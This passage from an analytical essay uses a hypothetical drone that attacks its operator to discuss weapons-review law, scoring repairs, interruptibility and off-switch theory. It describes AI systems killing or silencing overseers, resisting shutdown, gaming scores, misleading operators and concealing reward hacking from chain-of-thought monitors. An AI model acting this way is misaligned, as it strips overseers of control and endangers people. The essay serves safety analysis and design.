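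A simulation that shows no failures deserves more suspicion. Buchan points out that a weapon may distinguish combatants from civilians very well in tests while nobody can explain how. Without a sound technical explanation, its compliance "may be more luck than judgement". Developers often cannot explain what a neural network does, and its training data may be incomplete or artificial, so the weapon may act unpredictably in new surroundings.

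The same goes for clean runs in which the operator vetoed too few sites to make attacking the operator worthwhile. However, no one can currently explain every decision inside a neural network in full, and requiring such an explanation would rule out most modern AI weapons.

An explanation of how the weapon is built may be enough to settle a particular point. Suppose a separate lock blocks every missile until the lock receives a fresh, authenticated approval, and the drone's software can't alter the lock. Engineers can then explain why the drone cannot strike a refused site, even if they can't explain why its network prefers one route to another. They would still need to show that the drone cannot deceive the operator into approving the strike.

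If the reviewer rejects the drone, the written reasons should begin with the refused sites and the operator's inability to cancel an unlawful strike. The right to life is a further objection to putting the operator at risk, especially in trials. This objection is less certain on a battlefield because the relationship between human rights law and the law of armed conflict is, in Buchan's words, "tricky and contested".

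### Weapons that change after review

Legal clearance applies to the weapon that the reviewer examined. Australia's official guide extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through in-service use. Buchan disagrees with those who favour continuing review, among them the legal scholars Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders. Article 36 covers "new" weapons, and in Buchan's view an existing weapon becomes new only after a material change. Under that test, software that defended a state's own network would need another review if engineers modified it to pursue attackers on the attackers' networks, but a drone made smaller and lighter to save fuel would not.

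Hamilton's drone is a harder case, because a single added penalty makes it attack the tower instead of the operator. Reviewers who adopt Buchan's test should judge whether a change is material by comparing the drone's behaviour before and after it, since the amount of altered code is a poor guide.

Frequent updates make this test harder to apply. The Lieber Institute article describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Forces might need to update the software within hours, but under US Army rules, soldiers who substantially change a weapon's intended use or anticipated effects must obtain a new review from a central legal office. The article proposes letting lawyers in the field make preliminary reviews, delegating some decisions to regional commands, and creating a board that can fast-track urgent cases. It leaves open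 how much retraining should trigger a new review.

Local lawyers could probably handle many such updates. But even an update that only improves target recognition can affect the drone's incentive to attack its operator. The 50-point penalty that is large enough for ten sites is too small for 20, so an update that helps the drone find more sites could restore that incentive. Local lawyers need a short set of missions that test for this, and the authority to delay the update if the drone fails them.

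A weapon that keeps learning in service is even harder to review. Before it is fielded, the reviewer would have to predict what it will encounter, what it will learn and whether its resulting behaviour will be lawful. That may be impossible for a complex weapon on a changing battlefield. Such learning could be dangerous even if, as some argue, it only improves the weapon's methods and leaves its purpose unchanged. The drone in the story kills its operator as a better way to achieve its original purpose.

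In *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, Kwik (2025) accepts that even a careful review will miss some failures. In one of Kwik's hypothetical cases, drones kill civilians because a pattern on traditional clothing confuses them from a particular angle. Testers had checked typical local dress but not from that angle, and several platoons report similar deaths. Kwik wants armed forces to report such failures, analyse them and use the results to review the weapon again. Kwik considers this best practice but not necessarily a binding duty, especially under a narrow reading of the law.

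Repeated review, like monitoring in the field, cannot prevent the first death. It would be safer to stop the ten-site drone from learning in flight, retrain it between missions and test each version before it flies. The drone would adapt more slowly to a clever enemy, but the reviewer would have a fixed system to examine, whereas a drone that learns in flight could discover the ridge on its own.

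The two sides of the dispute may differ little in practice. A weapon can change materially through its own learning, so even under Buchan's narrower rule, someone has to keep monitoring it to know when a new review is due.

### Treaty talks in late 2026

States have not agreed a treaty specifically on autonomous weapons. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without authorising negotiations on a binding one. They gave an expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia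 were opposed. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the wording changed from "negotiate" to "elaborate" in the final hours after Russia objected. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, had called for a ban on autonomous weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. A binding rule in those terms would probably cover the ten-site drone without any argument over Article 51 or 57, and on Buchan's reading of Article 36, states that accepted it would have to review their existing weapons again.

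## Repairing the system and testing it again

When a drone attacks its simulated operator, its developers have to correct that behaviour without causing another harmful one. The trainers in Hamilton's story penalised the drone for killing its operator, and it destroyed the communications tower instead. Developers can catch that kind of mistake early by working out the score that every course of action would earn under each proposed repair.

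### Four repairs to the ten-site mission

The mission is the same as before. Each of the ten sites is worth 10 points, the operator vetoes four, and attacking the operator or the tower at the start uses one of the drone's ten engagements.

| Repair | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Hide behind the ridge | What still pays, or newly pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 90 | 90 | 100 | Silencing the operator |
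| Score only approved strikes | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Misreporting doubtful sites |
| Pay 10 points for each obeyed veto | 100 | 90 | 90 | 100 | Proposing false targets |
| Hold fire when the link is lost | 60 | 90 | 0 | 0 | Killing the operator while the link still works |
| Block shots at the operator and tower | 60 | Blocked | Blocked | 100 | Losing the link |

If only approved strikes score points, the drone earns nothing by killing the operator at the start, just as under an approval requirement. But this rule does not stop the drone from firing without permission. After striking the six approved sites, the drone has four weapons left, and it loses no points for using them on refused sites, so the rule also needs a deduction for unapproved strikes.

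The drone can still score 100 by sending misleading pictures of the four doubtful sites so that the operator approves them. Testers could compare its pictures with the simulator's record and void the score of any mission with a misleading picture. If they catch a share *d* of such missions, the drone scores 100(1 − *d*) on average by misreporting, which is less than 60 once *d* exceeds 0.4.

Awarding 10 points for each obeyed veto raises the obedient drone's score to 100, compared with 90 for one that attacks the operator or the tower. But a drone that hides behind the ridge also scores 100, so the scoring doesn't favor obedience over hiding. Awarding 11 points would break the tie by raising the obedient drone's score to 104, but it would also make an obeyed veto worth more than a destroyed site. The drone could then score higher by making good targets look doubtful.

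Giving a drone points for obeying vetoes also rewards it for reporting false targets. At 10 points each, twenty imaginary launchers that the operator refuses are worth 200 points, more than the whole mission. The operator has to examine every one and may approve one by mistake. The drone may therefore stop blocking vetoes but start provoking them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) covers a similar problem in its requirements for a shutdown mechanism, one of which is that a system should neither block its own shutdown nor cause it.

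If the drone must hold fire when it loses the link, it gains nothing from the tower or the ridge, because it can't strike anything after cutting itself off. The Pentagon's 2012 directive had a similar rule for some weapons. Whether the repair works depends on what counts as a link. If a radio signal from the control station is enough, a drone that kills the operator still has its link, receives no vetoes and destroys nine sites. The drone therefore needs regular proof that a live operator is there, such as a key press every few seconds.

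The time limit also matters, because a drone that holds fire only after 30 seconds of silence can release a weapon 20 seconds into a gap. A shorter limit prevents this but lets briefer jamming stop the drone from firing. If jamming covers three of the six permitted sites, a drone that obeys the limit earns 30 points instead of 60. The developers might let it continue against sites the operator approved before the link failed, but then it gains points by losing contact whenever the operator is about to withdraw an approval.

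Developers can also put limits in separate software that checks each shot and that the learned part can't alter. Because these limits don't depend on points, a working no-fire zone around the control station blocks a shot at it on a mission of any size, while a 50-point penalty for killing the operator is too small on a mission with 20 sites.

These limits fail if the system is wrong about what it is aiming at. A no-fire zone is in the wrong place if the control vehicle has moved, or if the drone's navigation is off by 400 metres. A rule against firing at friendly vehicles is even less reliable if the learned part decides which vehicles are friendly, because the drone then gains whenever it labels its own operator's vehicle a launcher, and training can reinforce that error. The separate software should have its own navigation and its own means of recognising friendly forces.

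A sensible design combines several of these repairs. The separate software could block shots at friendly positions and lock the weapons unless it has a recent signal from a live operator, while the scoring counts only approved strikes. The main way left for the drone to game the test would be to mislead the operator, so testers could concentrate on that. However, the drone would be much less useful when the operator's signal is jammed.

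### Learning that ignores interruptions

Researchers have also tried to change how a system learns from being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it earns nothing. The robot therefore averages only about 0.5 for carrying boxes, less than it earns for sorting, and has a reason to stay indoors. The person meant to keep the robot out of the rain but also changed what it learns about the job.

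Armstrong had earlier proposed compensating an agent for the reward it loses through an interruption, much as a payment for obeyed vetoes would. Orseau and Armstrong instead treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. When somebody presses the button, the agent follows a safe routine with probability θ and its learned behaviour otherwise:

chance of an action = θ × its chance under the safe routine + (1 − θ) × its chance under the learned behaviour

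*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if, despite many interruptions, it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The paper proves that Q-learning can have this property. Sarsa, a related method, lacks it because it learns from the action it takes next, even when an interruption forces that action. A simple modification fixes this. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents, which would matter for a group of drones because stopping one changes the situation the others learn from.

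A safely interruptible drone does not plan for vetoes, so it has no reason to kill its operator to prevent them. But the proof requires the drone to explore enough to learn, so θ, the probability that it obeys an interruption, must stay below 1 during learning and approach 1 only gradually. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the share of ignored interruptions falls in inverse proportion to the logarithm of time. With a constant of 1, the drone still ignores about 7 per cent of interruptions after a million steps, which is tolerable in a simulator but not with live weapons.

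The Q-learning proof also assumes that the agent can get from any situation to any other. In the field, a drone can't restore a site it has destroyed, although a simulator can reset the mission.

The assumption about the reward is a bigger problem for the ten-site drone. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the task's reward function is already correct, but this drone's function wrongly gives 10 points for a site the operator has refused. The drone would learn that all ten sites are worth destroying, though it would not resist being stopped. If the radio then failed by accident, the drone would bomb the four refused sites. The method may protect the operator, but the safety of people beside those sites would still depend on the drone holding fire when it loses contact.

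### The off-switch game

Another approach gives the system an incentive to seek the operator's decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human, but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off.

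Let U be the value of the action to the human, with zero for switching off. The robot doesn't know U, but it can take an average over the values it thinks possible, written E[U]. Acting at once is worth E[U]. If the human always permits good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the human replaces every negative value with zero. For each possible U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and zero, so the same is true of the averages:

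E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the drone estimates that a strike has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −40, because the launcher may be farm equipment. Striking at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40, or 5. Waiting for the operator's decision is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, or 9. The operator's veto is therefore worth 4 points to the drone, so killing the operator would lower its expected score.

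The result depends on how the drone interprets a veto. If it treats vetoes as random events, it learns nothing about U from them. The original ten-site drone does this. It takes each site to be worth 10 points and finds that the operator permits six in ten, so waiting is worth 6 and firing at once is worth 10. To benefit from the theorem, developers would have to build a drone that treats its points as an uncertain guide to what the operator wants. A larger penalty would not make the drone treat them that way.

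The operator must also be right often enough. Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whatever the stakes. Waiting is then worth 9 − 13*e*, which is more than 5 if *e* is below about 31 per cent. If the drone assigns a 99 per cent probability to the strike being good, it will wait only for an operator who errs less than about 4 per cent of the time. An overconfident drone therefore has an incentive to bypass a fairly competent operator.

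Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when little is at stake. They also assume that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting is then:

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S measures how sharply the human's willingness to permit an action rises with its value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty favours waiting only if the human's decisions track the value of the action. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

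Developers can't simply make the drone as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real uncertainty, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. A drone choosing among ten sites, several routes and several weapons has many possible actions.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the bell curve and the error model typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, if the human makes mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

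Another difficulty is that a drone often sees things its operator can't. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Garber and colleagues showed that such private information can lead even a robot that shares the human's aims to resist being switched off. For example, a drone might have a clear view of a launcher while its operator looks at a delayed picture, and conclude that the operator's veto is a mistake.

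Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the robot can learn about the goal only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable the switch, gather the information and then decide for itself. A drone could gather more information by flying closer and taking better pictures. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures more broadly that agents normally treat their goals as settled, in which case the argument for waiting for the human's decision fails. It also reports the AI researcher Paul Christiano's rival view that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown could produce lasting deference.

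Some recent work doesn't rely on the agent being uncertain about its goal. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of separate utilities can guarantee corrigibility, meaning that the agent accepts shutdown and correction, in a one-round version of the game with private information. The utilities are ranked lexicographically, so the agent compares options on a lower-ranked utility only when they tie on the higher ones. If a working veto ranked above destroying sites, no number of destroyed sites could make up for silencing the operator. Developers would still have to define a working veto in terms the drone can measure, and the drone might satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose.

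None of these proofs certifies a trained weapon. For now, they mainly help a repair team choose a design. They give the team reason to build a drone that represents its uncertainty accurately, and to avoid one that treats vetoes as just another obstacle in its environment.

### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A repair can also remove the evidence of a problem without fixing it. In October 2026, Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected a model's written reasoning.

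*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end. If the number of shortcuts rose in line with the signs in the solutions, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

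This was a small run and not part of any production model. But Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. So the penalty is a likely reason the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

The same thing could happen with a drone that records its plans. Suppose it logs that it flew behind the ridge to lose contact, and the trainers deduct 50 points for each such entry. Hiding now earns 50 points if the drone logs the reason, obeying earns 60, and hiding without logging the reason still earns 100. If training can change what goes into the log, it will favour a drone that hides and leaves the reason out. The trainers would see the entries disappear and might think they had fixed the drone.

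They should deduct the points for the loss of contact itself, as measured by the simulator or by a recorder the drone can't influence. Hiding then earns 50 points whatever the log contains. The drone will also lose points for accidental losses of contact, which may make it avoid useful routes, but they can still use the log to find out what happened.

Logs of a model's written reasoning may become less dependable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning, though they call their measures imperfect. If a language model plans the drone's missions, developers shouldn't rely on the model's written reasoning alone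 to show that a repair has worked.

### What to test again

Testers should begin with the mission that exposed the failure and then change its details. In *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017) trained agents to reach a goal along the edge of a lava field. When the lava moved by one row, the agents walked straight into it. A repair that works in the original mission may fail in the same way when the control station moves.

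The team also needs to repeat the trials for every other way of silencing the operator, including the ones the drone passed before. A repair changes what each of them earns, and retraining may change which of them the drone finds. After that come tests aimed at the weakness of the particular repair:

- If only approved strikes score, testers should compare the picture the operator receives with what is really there.
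- If obeyed vetoes earn points, they should count proposals for targets that don't exist.
- If the drone holds fire without a link, they should try short gaps, forged signals and a station that transmits after its operator has died.
- If separate software blocks certain shots, they should give it false positions and wrongly labelled vehicles.

The drone must still be able to do its job after the repair. A drone that never fires will pass every test for attacks on its operator. Testers should therefore also check how many permitted sites it destroys, and whether it asks for approval so often that the operator starts approving requests without looking at them.

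Earlier clean runs don't count towards a retrained drone's failure rate. If the team has added a lock without retraining the drone, the old results are still useful for understanding the drone, but they don't show how it behaves when the lock blocks a shot.

Repeated attempts make a false pass more likely. In a trial that requires 299 clean runs, a drone that attacks in 1 per cent of missions has about a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If a team submits ten repaired versions, all equally unsafe, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. To keep the overall chance near 5 per cent, testers would need to require 528 clean runs from each version, which lowers its chance of passing by luck to about 0.5 per cent. Testers should report how many versions failed before the one that passed.

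Test missions can also become less reliable with reuse. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that repeatedly tuning a weapon for one setting can fit it too closely to its test conditions. It may then perform badly in places that were included in its training but not in its field trials. The final test of a repaired drone should therefore use scenarios withheld during its repair.

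### Whether to continue after a failure

Wood thinks that a drone that attacked its operator in a simulation should go back for more work, because tests are meant to find such behaviour. Wood argues that demands to cancel a project after every setback make weapons more dangerous. Punishing failure leads teams to hide errors without making them better engineers, and those errors may then reach the battlefield.

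The Google case lends some support to this. Engineers and trained models are very different, but a penalty for visible failure rewards both for failing where nobody can see. The comparison also raises a problem for Wood, because if a repair can hide a fault as easily as remove it, a team that is allowed to keep repairing may end up with a drone that looks safe only because its faults are hidden.

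Even after Hamilton's story was corrected, campaigners for binding limits, quoted by Wood, said it showed "the urgent need for international law on autonomy in weapons systems". They wanted that law to guarantee meaningful human control. Wood replies that this is somewhat beside the point, because the imagined drone was already under human control and its operator could stop an attack. That reply is weak because the drone escaped control by killing the operator, which shows that a formal power to veto may not be enough.

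*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, written by Colijn and Podar for the youth campaign group Encode Justice, makes a fuller case against relying on tests. Colijn and Podar argue that testers can't measure a danger nobody has thought to measure, and that draft treaty language relies too heavily on testing and human control. They imagine a weapon ordered to defend an area "at all costs" that ignores its commanders' attempts to recall it. They call for regulation of the algorithms themselves, a global consensus and adaptable oversight.

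Colijn and Podar use hypothetical examples and sometimes treat a possible failure as a certain one. In the gridworld with an off switch, one algorithm learned to disable the switch and the other did not. Besides testing for known dangers, a careful team can block whole classes of action with separate locks. But Colijn and Podar are right that a clean trial can't rule out a failure it had no means of revealing, and Wood's only answer is to look as hard as possible.

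If developers can't remove a problem, Wood wants governments to decide whether they can reduce the risk enough or should scrap the project, and says that some failures "cannot and should not be tolerated". Campaigners object partly because Wood leaves this judgement to the agencies that develop the weapon, case by case. They want a rule that binds those agencies beforehand, because an agency that has spent years on a drone has a strong interest in believing that the next repair will work.

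Simmons-Edler and colleagues take a position between the two. They note that no binding standards govern how states design, validate or field military AI, and they think calls for bans or strict human control lack the technical detail to deal with how these systems behave. They propose closer oversight of any weapon that needs machine learning to work and helps to decide on the use of force. The ten-site drone would meet both criteria, whether or not its makers called it autonomous.

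A binding limit need not encourage the concealment that Wood fears. Cancelling any project that reports an attack on an operator would punish teams for testing honestly, but a rule that forbids every drone from firing when it receives no signal would apply whether or not a team had found a failure, so no team could avoid it by hiding one. The rule would also restrict drones that are safe without it, and supporters of rapid fielding would object that an enemy with a jammer could stop them all from firing.

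Without such a law, a programme can still set its own stopping rule before the first trial. It might continue if a repair makes obedience the highest-scoring option, or if a separate lock blocks the attack for reasons engineers can explain. It might stop if several repairs in a row only make the drone fail in a different way, or if the only sign of success is that the drone no longer records what it is doing. The programme could then require approval for every shot instead of relying on a veto, or give up the weapon.
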